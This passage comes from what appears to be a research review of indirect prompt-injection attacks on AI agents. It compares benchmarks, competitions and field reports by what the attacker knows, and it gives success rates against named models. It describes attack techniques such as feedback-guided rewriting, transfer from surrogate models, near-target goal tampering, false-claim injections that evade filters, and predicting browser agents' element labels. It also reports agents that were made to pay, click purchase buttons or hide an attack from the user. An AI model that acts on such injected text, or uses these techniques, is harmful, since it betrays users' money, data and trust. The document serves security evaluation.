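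| Chen, Zhang and Tramèr | Yes | Whether the attack succeeded and, in the main tests, whether the user's task did |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | No | The agent's visible actions and their results |
| Ma and colleagues | No | How many times the attack succeeded |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | Nothing on the test cases, full records during practice |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on feedback in *IterInject*. Their program labels each failed attempt as ignored, detected or partly successful, adds a description of what the agent did, and has a language model revise the attack text. They tested the parts of this process separately on Qwen3.5-27B, using cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Texts that started from known disguises reached a direct harmful goal in 24.2% of 120 cases without revision and 66.7% with revision after feedback. For attacks that had to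 find private data and send it out, success rose from 18.8% to 34.4% of 128 cases.

Revision averaged only about two and a half rounds per case, but some of the improvement may still come from the extra attempts themselves. No experiment tested this by letting the program try several new texts without seeing why earlier ones had failed. The starting text also mattered. When the program began with a plain statement of the goal, revision raised the rate for direct harm only from zero to 18.3%.

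The attacker can also learn about the task from this kind of feedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the user's instruction but can watch the agent's actions and the results its tools return. If the assistant in the mailbox example searches for "invoice" and opens messages from a printing company, anyone watching can guess what the employee asked. Hiding the request from an attacker who can see the agent's steps therefore conceals much less than it appears to.

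Chen, Zhang and Tramèr let the attacker see less. Their attack, AutoInject, trains a small language model by trial and error to write a short addition to a fixed injection. The model gets up to 260 attempts on each case, and after each one it receives a signal of whether the attack succeeded but doesn't see the agent's reply. Because nearly all early attempts fail, a second model also compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5 nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best fixed templates.

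AutoInject appears to count a case as broken if any of its attempts worked, while each template was tried only once, so these differences partly reflect repeated attempts. They also reflect information that an outsider wouldn't have. AutoInject used the user's request and, in the main tests, feedback on whether the agent had finished the user's task. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr acknowledge that an attacker could realistically observe whether the task was finished only in an environment the attacker controls.

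The AutoInject paper tests the attack in the banking environment with parts removed one at a time. The full attack succeeded in 36.6% of cases on GPT-5 nano, and the version without the comparing model succeeded in 25.0%. On GPT-4.1 nano, an easier target, removing that model lowered the rate by less than three percentage points. The paper calls the comparisons "feedback", but the attacker's own second model produces them without any information from the target. Even with both the comparisons and the learning removed, the attack succeeded in 17.4% of cases on GPT-5 nano, because it still had 260 attempts and a signal showing which had worked. No version of the test removed that signal, so the paper does not measure how much it contributes.

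Comparing AutoInject with Hofer and colleagues' black-box search doesn't show that AutoInject is the stronger attack, or that an attacker does just as well without seeing the agent's replies. On the same 80 pairs with Qwen3-4B, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report 42.5% for AutoInject and 36.6% for the black-box search. However, the search used GPT-5 mini as the writer for that result, and it reached 44.6% with GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues also report a rate per trial, which is a stricter measure.

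Detailed feedback can also be unreliable. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, the scoring model labelled every successful attack correctly, but only 52.3% of the attacks it labelled successful had reached their goal. Together with its overall accuracy of 53.1%, this implies that it labelled about 98% of all attacks successful. AutoInject's attacker instead received AgentDojo's own verdict, which is correct but only a yes or no.

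### Counting successes without seeing failures

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "black-box" attacker who is closer to a real outsider. He knows neither the user's request nor which defence is running. If his text redirects payments to his own account, he can count the payments that arrive, but not the agents that read the text and ignored it. His program ranks texts by number of successes and has a language model write new ones based on that ranking.

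He maximizes a sum of the same form as Hofer and colleagues' universal sum, except that each term is an observed success or failure instead of a probability. He collects these results from the system he is attacking, whereas the universal attacker uses practice cases. By counting successes, he got past PIGuard in 28.0% of cases, even though he could not identify the defence and it stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini.

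This attacker needs to post text where many users' agents will read it, such as in a hotel review, and to keep replacing it without anyone removing it. An attacker who wants one particular email from one employee can't collect results from many agents this way.

### Practising beforehand instead

An attacker who gets only one attempt can still learn from practice. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVOR, a program that turns its successes and failures on practice cases into general advice on writing injections. For each new case, SAVOR receives the user's request, the agent's role and the attacker's goal, then writes a single text and gets no feedback.

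Hou and colleagues compared SAVOR with IterInject, which could make up to five attempts per case and revise its text between them. Both methods attacked agents whose prompts included one of two defences. The table gives success rates averaged over the two defences, on 200 cases from Agent Security Bench and 60 from a new benchmark, OpenClaw-IPI, whose tools actually run.

| Target model | Agent Security Bench, SAVOR | Agent Security Bench, IterInject | OpenClaw-IPI, SAVOR | OpenClaw-IPI, IterInject |
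|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3% | 58.5% | 82.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 57.8% | 39.5% | 60.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 41.7% |

SAVOR was more successful in every setting, so one well-prepared attempt can work better than five attempts with feedback. But its attacker had plenty of feedback before the test, from a practice set of 1,600 cases on Agent Security Bench and 480 on OpenClaw-IPI, and could inspect complete records of the attacks that failed. The test used new attacker tools or goals, although the target models and defences appear to have been the same as in practice. Hou and colleagues ran each condition once and treat the narrowest differences as ties, which is sensible because 7.5 points on OpenClaw-IPI is between four and five cases.

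One of their tests estimates how much the success rate drops when an attacker practises against the wrong defence. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they took the advice learned under one of the two defences and used it against the other. The success rate was 72.5% on Agent Security Bench, compared with 76.0% after practice on the right defence. On OpenClaw-IPI, it was 68.3% compared with 83.3%, a loss of nine cases out of 60. Both defences work through the prompt, so the drop could be larger if one of them were a filter or a restriction on the agent's tools.

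### Practising on a different model

An attacker who can't query the target model can prepare his text on another model, which is called a transfer attack. Hofer and colleagues tested this with gradient attacks prepared on Qwen3-4B. They chose 20 task pairs and used only texts that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the rates in the table are higher than an attacker would get by transferring every text he prepared.

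| Target model | Single-task text | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the attacks kept between a third and three-quarters of their original success rate, even on a model almost 60 times larger. They mostly failed on models from other companies. Knowing the target's family therefore helps with this type of attack, at least if the family includes an open-weight model. Unlike in the AgentDojo name experiment, the attacker can use the name to choose a model to practise on.

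Universal texts also transferred better than single-task ones. Single-task texts led by 14 points on the original model but trailed by 11 on Qwen3-32B. Fitting a text closely to one task and one model may make it depend on details that another model does not share. The result is tentative because it is based on only 20 pairs, but it suggests that an attacker who is unsure of the model would do better with a less closely tailored text, even if he knows the task.

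Hofer and colleagues say more generally that attacks prepared on small open models do not transfer to frontier models, but they tested this only with the gradient method's gibberish. They did not test the readable texts from the black-box search, their stronger method. Those texts might depend less on how a particular model processes unusual strings. However, they may also transfer poorly, since 95 successful attacks on a Qwen model all failed on closed models in a large public competition that Hofer and colleagues cite.

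AutoInject's transfer results are less consistent. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr prepared texts on GPT-5 nano and tried them on other models without further feedback. In one test, with a fixed goal and 16 banking tasks, the texts succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini but 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another, with eight pairs from all four environments, they succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second Gemini result seems to contradict the idea that attacks rarely transfer between different companies' models.

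The fixed part of the injection could explain some of that success. The paper's main text says that AutoInject adds its words to a bare instruction, but its appendix shows AgentDojo's standard template instead. That template alone succeeds in 23.6% of all cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr don't report how the fixed part alone performs on the eight pairs. Their most widely reusable addition, a string of apparent nonsense, worked on 70 of the 949 AgentDojo cases on this model, compared with roughly 224 for the standard template.

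The model an attacker practises on can also distort comparisons between defenders. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan trained against Anthropic's Claude models. The report advises caution in comparing models on these tests. A model from another company might do well because it resists injections, or because Shade had learned to exploit weaknesses that model doesn't have.

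### Models newer than GPT-5

No one appears to have repeated Hofer and colleagues' full comparison on a model newer than GPT-5. AutoInject's newest target is GPT-5 nano. It mentions Claude Haiku 4.5 only to note that the model kept asking for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo can't handle. Several other studies cover newer models, but each tests only one combination of model access and task knowledge.

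Their results give no reason to treat GPT-5's 4.7% as typical. With one attempt per case, SAVOR succeeded about half the time on GPT-5.4 mini. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect injections succeeded 66.2% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 58.1% on GPT-5.4 when the agents ran on OpenAI's own framework. The rate was 56.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, each on its own developer's framework. Moving GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to a different framework, OpenClaw, changed each model's rate by at most three percentage points.

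The tasks and goals differ, so these rates don't show that GPT-5.2 is easier to attack than GPT-5. Some of the most effective attacks in the legal tasks changed the recipient of an email or inserted damaging statements into a document that the agent was already preparing. Like the few attacks that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiment, these had goals that looked like part of the job. A benchmark with many such goals will produce higher success rates on models that ignore open commands, and an attacker who knows the domain can choose them.

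*Divide and Inject* (2026) used an adaptive search to attack three OpenAI models of different ages in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments. On average across the environments, the attacks succeeded in about 67% of trials on GPT-4.1, 49% on GPT-5.1 and 15% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Attacks on the newest model still succeeded in 37% of the email trials, but none succeeded in Slack. The percentages are consistent with only 27 trials per model in each environment, which is enough to show a large drop between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna but not to measure it precisely. The experiment did not vary the attacker's knowledge of the task, so it can't show whether that knowledge has become more valuable as models have become harder to attack.

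## Three 2026 evaluations that show the attacker different amounts of the task

Hofer and colleagues deliberately varied how much the attacker knows about the task, but most evaluations fix this at one level, and the level differs widely between them. In three evaluations from 2026, the attacker cannot see inside the language model but knows very different amounts about the task. In a public competition, participants read the whole conversation up to the point of attack. In a benchmark of slightly altered answers, the program that writes the attacks also receives the correct next step. In a benchmark from Amazon, the attacker is a supplier, contributor or customer who has never seen the user's request.

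### A competition with the conversation on view

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios cover agents that call tools (18), coding agents (15) and agents that operate a graphical interface (8).

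Each scenario starts partway through a conversation. The user has made a request, the agent has called its tools, and the latest tool result contains a gap for the participant's text. The participant can read everything before the gap and knows the exact harmful tool call the agent must make, including its arguments. The participant sees which tools the agent has used, but not their full definitions. In the mailbox example, this is like reading the employee's screen until the assistant opens the attacker's email, and only then writing that email.

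The agent then has one turn and can make several tool calls in it. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack must pass two checks. A program checks whether the agent performed the harmful action, and a language model scores the agent's final answer, mainly for whether it hides the attack from the user. The harmful action is always close to the user's task. In one scenario, the attack must get an agent that is looking for urgent emails to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

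Participants knew the models only by pseudonyms. They saw the agent's response to every attempt and could then submit the attack for a verdict. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These models all date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan held the competition again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It has also opened a three-week bug bounty on production agents, and the bounty covers the software around the model.

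### Attempts, submissions and scenarios

After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. These counts give two success rates for the same attacks:

8,648 / 271,588 ≈ 3.2% of attempts

8,648 / 67,634 ≈ 12.8% of submissions

The second rate is four times as high because participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts, and chose which ones after seeing what the agent had done. The first rate counts every attempt, including those the participant could see had failed. It may also miss some successes, because nobody judged the 203,954 attempts that weren't submitted. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts as the denominator for their main results.

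The organisers also tested how often a successful attack works again, rerunning up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again on the model they had first worked against. An attacker who must try every draft on the live system faces a success rate of 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, while one who can practise on a private copy and send only a text that has already worked there might succeed at least half the time in the same situation.

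A third way to measure success is by the share of scenarios in which participants beat the model at least once. They beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These results by model leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Attempts on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often as attempts on Claude, but the share of scenarios beaten was only about three times as high. This share is a form of Success@N with a very large N, since participants averaged more than 300 attempts per scenario on Claude and more than 500 on Gemini.

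### An upper bound on what?

Dziemian and colleagues call their threat model more permissive than typical real conditions and conclude that their results represent "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". The description is fair, since an outsider can rarely read the conversation or learn the identifier of the message he wants the agent to mark. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters and disabled step-by-step reasoning on most models. Reasoning may offer some protection. When the organisers reran the successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

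Although the competition's conditions were permissive, its measured rates are not an upper bound. They are averages over everything the participants tried, including weak attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with less information could do better. The best possible attack by someone who can read the conversation would set a limit for attackers who can't, since he could always ignore what he reads, but the competition didn't measure that attack.

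The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, so the attack success rate against a model depends partly on which scenarios people found interesting or easy. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues find no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate. This makes the ranking of the models more credible, but not the absolute rates, which the researchers warn against reading as measures of security in deployment.

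The concealment requirement lowers the rates further, though an attacker who has already received the money may not care if the user finds out later. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on its final answer, so its reported rate is 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share was 24% and the reported rate was 0.5%, so it performed the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

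The participants also lacked advantages that a real attacker may have, such as knowing the model's name and the full tool definitions, or being able to plant text in several places or respond to what the agent does. The researchers limit their claim to a single turn, but even within one turn the rates are averages across a large crowd.

Some evidence suggests that participants did not need everything they could see. One person's template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The person still had to know the target action, but a template that needs so little adjustment cannot depend much on the details of each conversation. The organisers found the template by comparing successful attacks, so its success rate is unknown.

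This competition also produced the 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but failed on every closed model. They are weaker evidence of poor transfer than they seemed, because the organisers reran 276 successful Qwen attacks on other models and picked the 95 that failed on every closed one. Of all 276, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on less resistant models.

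Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 transferred much better, with success rates from 44% to 81% across the other models, though there were only 44 such attacks. An attacker who doesn't know the target model might therefore do well to practise on the most resistant model available, provided he can find an attack that works on it.

### Attacks written from the correct answer

*On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) presents NTBench, a benchmark of what it calls near-target attacks, whose goals closely resemble the correct outcome. Suppose a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. A near-target attack would have the model write the same announcement with an 11 a.m. start, whereas a conventional attack would have it do something unrelated instead.

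A language model writes the attacks. It receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and a reference solution, which it needs because the attacks slightly alter the correct outcome. When the target is an agent, the reference solution is the next correct step, including the tool's name and arguments. In one banking case, the agent is about to schedule a recurring payment of 50.0. One attack asks it to start the payment a day later, and another asks it to change the amount to 51.0. To do the same in the mailbox example, the attacker would have to know that the employee had asked about the printing company's invoice and what the right answer was.

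Like Hofer and colleagues, the paper applies "black-box" only to the language model. But this black-box attacker knows more about what the agent should do next than most users would. The paper acknowledges that the program's access is "broader than knowledge of the user request alone". However, the attacker gets no feedback. NTBench fixes its attacks before the test and uses them unchanged on every model.

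The near targets in one set only have to be wrong, while those in the other have to be harmful, for example by causing a financial loss or revealing private data. The paper compares both sets with ordinary goals drawn at random from existing benchmarks. It tests seven models on about 1,400 language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, and on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn. Each case gets three attempts with different texts, and the results are Success@3 rates. The table gives the agent results.

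| Model | AgentDojo, ordinary goal | AgentDojo, wrong target | AgentDojo, harmful target | AgentDyn, ordinary goal | AgentDyn, wrong target | AgentDyn, harmful target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
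| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |

Near-target attacks did better than ordinary ones on every model, especially when the target only had to be wrong. The same pattern held on the language tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol followed 0.4% of ordinary injections and 33.0% of those with wrong targets. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. A developer who tested either model only with ordinary goals would have thought it almost immune.

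The results for harmful targets are less clear. The percentages suggest that each AgentDojo figure is based on about 140 cases, so the 2.8% and 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 are probably four cases and two.

On the agent tasks, the two kinds of attack also face different tests. A near-target attack succeeds if the agent makes a particular tool call with the right key arguments. An ordinary attack has to produce the change in the environment that the original benchmark requires, which can take several steps. Part of the gap may therefore come from the near-target attack's easier test. The language tasks largely avoid this problem, because the same judge model scores both kinds of attack on whether the tested model followed them.

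NTBench does not show how much the reference solution helped the attacker, because near-target attacks differ from ordinary ones in both their goal and the information the attacker has. Separating these effects would require an attacker who aims at near targets but has to guess the correct answer. Many near targets would also be of little use to a real attacker, who gains nothing, for example, when a payment starts one day late. The paper notes that its results do not establish that near targets help an attacker who already has a fixed objective.

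The choice of targets also affects which model looks safest. On the language tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate for wrong targets, at 9.6%, half of Claude Opus 5's 19.2%. The paper ranks Claude first for harmful targets, but Claude's 4.1% and Gemini's 4.3% differ by only about three cases.

### Attackers who know their role but not the request

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, also study attacks that alter the current task instead of replacing it, but their attacker knows much less. He is a legitimate participant in the agent's environment, such as a vendor who shares documents with a company, a contributor to a software repository, or a buyer or seller in an online marketplace. He knows the environment's public structure and can foresee what kind of decision an agent might use his material to make. He does not know the user's exact request,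 the contents of internal records that his role gives him no access to, or other people's private information. He can write only where his role normally allows, and he can't watch the agent.

In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute and specifies that the platform's order record determines the refund. That record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in his evidence. He can try to influence the agent without giving it instructions, by misstating the refund policy or claiming that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues call this "task tampering".

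An attack of this kind can look like ordinary dishonesty, so they count planted text as an injection only if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. If the printing company in the mailbox example misstated the due date of its own invoice, that would be misinformation, because the assistant relies on the company for that fact. But if the employee has told the assistant to pay the amount in the purchase order and the invoice claims that a higher amount applies, the claim is an injection.

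The benchmark's 90 cases, selected from 111 designs, are set in a company's office software (28), a software repository (31) and a marketplace (31). Within each case, the harmful outcome stays the same while the planted text varies. The text contains either a direct request for the outcome or a false claim about one of five things, such as the rules or the current state of affairs. This gives 1,343 attacks of a single type, plus one attack per case that combines several types.

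### Why the agent always reaches the decision

An attacker who doesn't know the user's request cannot ensure that the agent will face the decision he wants to influence. The buyer's false evidence has no effect if the user only asks for a list of open disputes. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues therefore paired each attack with a task that requires the decision, and measured success only for these matched cases. Before the main test, they replaced each attack with a harmless marker to check that the agent would read the planted text.

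Including tasks that never lead to the decision would have made the success rate depend heavily on how many were included, an arbitrary choice. A model could also have appeared robust only because it never read the attack. The drawback of leaving these tasks out, as with AgentDojo, is that the success rate covers only requests that lead to the decision. If only one real request in ten did, a 17% success rate would fall to 1.7% of all requests.

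The matching also gives the attacks some of the task knowledge that the attacker is supposed to lack. The researchers designed each attack and its task together, though they restricted the text to what someone in the attacker's role could know or invent. In the case the paper prints in full, a seller tries to discredit a buyer's camera tests. Some of the planted texts mention the speed the buyer measured, the lens and the number of test sequences. The paper's list of what the seller needs to know includes only that the buyer submitted test results showing poor performance.

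A real seller might be able to read the buyer's evidence, but he would then know a lot about the task. As a party to the dispute, he can also predict that somebody will ask the agent to resolve it. A vendor who adds a paragraph to a shared document has a much vaguer idea of what the agent will do with it. The assumption that the attacker "does not know the exact task" therefore covers attackers with quite different chances of guessing it.

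### What false claims achieved

Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average across five models, from 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek V3.1. The table breaks the average down by type of attack. The last column shows the results when a filter from the DRIFT defence removes suspected injections from tool results.

| What the planted text does | No defence | DRIFT's filter |
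|---|---|---|
| Asks for the outcome directly | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Misstates the rule for the decision | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Misstates the consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Misstates which actions are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Misinterprets information the agent has seen | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Misstates the current situation | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Combines several of these | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues stress that three kinds of false claim succeeded more often than direct requests when there was no defence. Their uncertainty estimates clearly support this only for false rules, which led by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). The intervals for the other two include zero. The evidence is stronger for the results with the filter, where false claims about the current situation succeeded 9.7 points more often than direct requests (interval 5.9 to 14.0). Such claims look like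 ordinary data, so the filter misses more of them.

With hand-written policies, Progent had stopped every fixed attack template in Ji and colleagues' tests. In this evaluation a language model wrote the policies, and Progent barely helped, with attacks still succeeding in 15.4% of runs. The attacks change an amount or a recipient in a call that the task requires, so a rule about which tools the agent may use doesn't stop them. An attacker can benefit from this weakness without knowing that the agent uses Progent. CaMeL reduced the success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks.

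The researchers also tested whether an attacker gains from practising against a stand-in for the filter. They rewrote the attacks to evade a similar detector, which saw only the planted text and the email or document around it. For attacks that made false claims about the current situation, the rewriting cut the stand-in's detection rate from 66% to 32%. But the success rate of these attacks against the deployed filter, averaged over four models, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.8%. Fooling the stand-in did not help the attacker, although the rewriting aimed only to avoid detection, not to persuade the agent.

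### Which numbers can be compared

The table sets out what each evaluation gave its attackers.

| | Competition | NTBench | Task tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Visible, with the whole conversation so far | Given | Unknown, but the attacker's role gives hints |
| Correct solution | Not given | Given, including the agent's next step | Not given |
| Tools | Those used so far, without full definitions | Descriptions of the available tools | Public structure of the environment |
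| Inside of the model | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| What the attacker controls | A fixed part of one outside source | Text added at one designated place | Content that his role normally controls |
| Who sets the goal | Organisers | Attack-writing program | Researchers, to suit the role |
| Feedback from the tested model | Agent's response, and a verdict on request | None | None |
| What counts as one trial | One attempt | One case with three attempts | One run |
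| Success rates by model, undefended agents | 0.5% to 8.5% | 7.5% to 43.4% (wrong targets), 2.8% to 21.1% (harmful targets) | 11.1% to 23.2% |

Like AgentDojo, all three evaluations ensure that the agent encounters the attack, so their success rates don't account for the chance that an agent would never see it. The competition puts the attack in the latest tool result, NTBench uses only places that the agent reads when there is no attack, and the task-tampering benchmark matches tasks to attacks.

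The rates in the last row shouldn't be compared directly. Two of the evaluations tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks on it succeeded in 1.0% of attempts in the competition, where participants could read the request, and in 11.1% of task-tampering runs, where the attacker could not. Knowing less cannot have made the attacks better, so the higher rate must come from other differences between the evaluations.

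Differences in counting could explain a gap this large. If participants submitted a quarter of their attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as they did overall, 1.0% of attempts would be about 4% of submissions. Only 37% of the harmful actions on this model also passed the check on the final answer, so without that requirement the rate would be about 11% of submissions. The close match with the task-tampering result is a coincidence, since the tasks and goals are different.

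Results from NTBench and the task-tampering benchmark can be expressed in the same unit, the share of cases in which at least one of three attacks succeeds. For the task-tampering benchmark, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues estimate that this share, without a defence, averages 24.8% for direct requests and 33.3% for the other types. For NTBench's harmful targets on agents, it ranges from 2.8% to 21.1%. But the two benchmarks have no model in common, and NTBench's models are mostly newer, so the difference could reflect the models, the goals or the wording as easily as the attacker's knowledge.

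Comparisons within each evaluation are more reliable. NTBench and the task-tampering benchmark run identical texts on every model, so readers can use the results to rank models on those particular attacks, and can also use the task-tampering results to rank defences. The competition gives a rougher ranking because participants chose where to focus their effort, although Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant model when the organisers ran the same set of successful attacks on every model. None of these comparisons measures how much the attacker's view of the task affected the results, because each evaluation gave all its attackers the same kind of view.

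## What attackers of deployed agents know

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the attacker could know, but attackers of deployed agents have to find things out for themselves. Injections left on public websites give some idea of what real attackers have learned, and tests on commercial products and live installations show what they could learn.

### Injections on the open web

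In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. A program picked out pages containing phrases typical of known injections. Most matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then assessed the intent of each text and whether it looked out of place, and people checked the results.

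Most of the genuine injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep agents away from a site. A few were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the agent delete the files on the user's computer. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the absolute increase is unknown.

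In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported finding pages aimed at agents that can make payments, including one with complete details for a PayPal transaction, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it considers a sign of organised tooling.

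Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from mid-2026, describes two campaigns in which attackers manipulated search results so that agents would find their pages. In one, they used false documentation for a programming library, with instructions hidden from human visitors for agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. In the other, they imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents that the imitation was the official site.

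Zscaler then ran its own agent on these pages with 26 language models. The agent could browse and make payments in a sandbox, with no spending limit. Four models paid for the licence: two of Meta's Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. That is 15% of the models, whereas attack success rates usually count trials. The DeBank imitation fooled GPT-5.4 when the agent saw it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent saw nothing else. It fooled no model that could compare it with the official site.

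Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but it measured them on its own agent and does not identify any user whose agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, though in larger amounts than this page requested. The page also asks human visitors to pay, so even a matching payment would not prove that an agent made it.

### What the authors of these pages probably knew

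None of these reports identifies the attackers, so what they knew can only be inferred from what they wrote.

The attackers probably did not know which model would read their text. Many of the phrases that Google and Forcepoint searched for address any AI system, and an attacker who knew the model would have less reason to write so generally. The attackers also seem to have had only a general idea of the framework. The false documentation works only on an agent that reads hidden text and can make payments, but nothing Zscaler describes depends on a particular product's tool schemas.

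The attacker who wrote the false documentation probably knew more about the task. An agent is most likely to find that page while helping a developer with the library, and buying a licence is a plausible step in that work. The attacker could not know who would ask or how they would word the request, but largely chose the task by choosing the page's topic. The attacker in the ToolHijacker experiments did the same by publishing a tool for one type of request.

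Some attackers can predict the task even better. A security company's report, reposted as MalwareTips' *Fooling AI Agents*, includes a case of text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The advertiser submits the material, so he can expect the system to read it and knows that it will decide whether to approve the ad.

An attacker who asks for money also gets some feedback, because he can see whether it arrives. Forcepoint found one widely distributed text that may have been a test to find vulnerable systems before a more harmful attack. If so, its author was in much the same position as the attacker in the AutoDojo study, who can count only his successes.

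### Why a closed product can be predictable

An attacker who studies a particular product can plant text that imitates data the agent trusts, such as the name of an email's sender, rather than text that gives the agent an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent's framework presents such data to the model.

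A browsing agent's framework condenses a web page into a list for the model and labels each button or piece of text. To click a button, the model names its label, and the framework looks up the matching button. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser all number these labels in order, so an attacker who can open the same page can predict the purchase button's label. In a demonstration on a test shop, a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise customer reviews, and text in one review led it to click the purchase button while it was trying to read more.

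An attacker can observe what a closed product does by using it, even though the vendor does not publish the source code. The code that labels a page usually follows fixed rules, unlike a language model, which may respond differently each time. Every customer gets the same code, and part of it often runs on the customer's own computer. Closed products also use public components. The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all read GitHub discussions through GitHub's own open-source tools.

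Choi and colleagues list 13 formats they recovered from agents. They could see four in the agent's output and read one in open-source code. They found another three by reverse-engineering software on their own computers. The remaining five came from the vendors' servers, so the researchers had to jailbreak the model to get them, which doesn't always work.

OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the attack because it gives each element a new random label when it runs. Choi and colleagues tested how much that protection depends on the attacker's ignorance. They gave six models pages in Nanobrowser's format, with either numbered or random labels, and counted an attack as successful if the model returned the attacker's data.

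| Model | Numbered labels | Random labels, no guess or a wrong guess | Random labels, correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |

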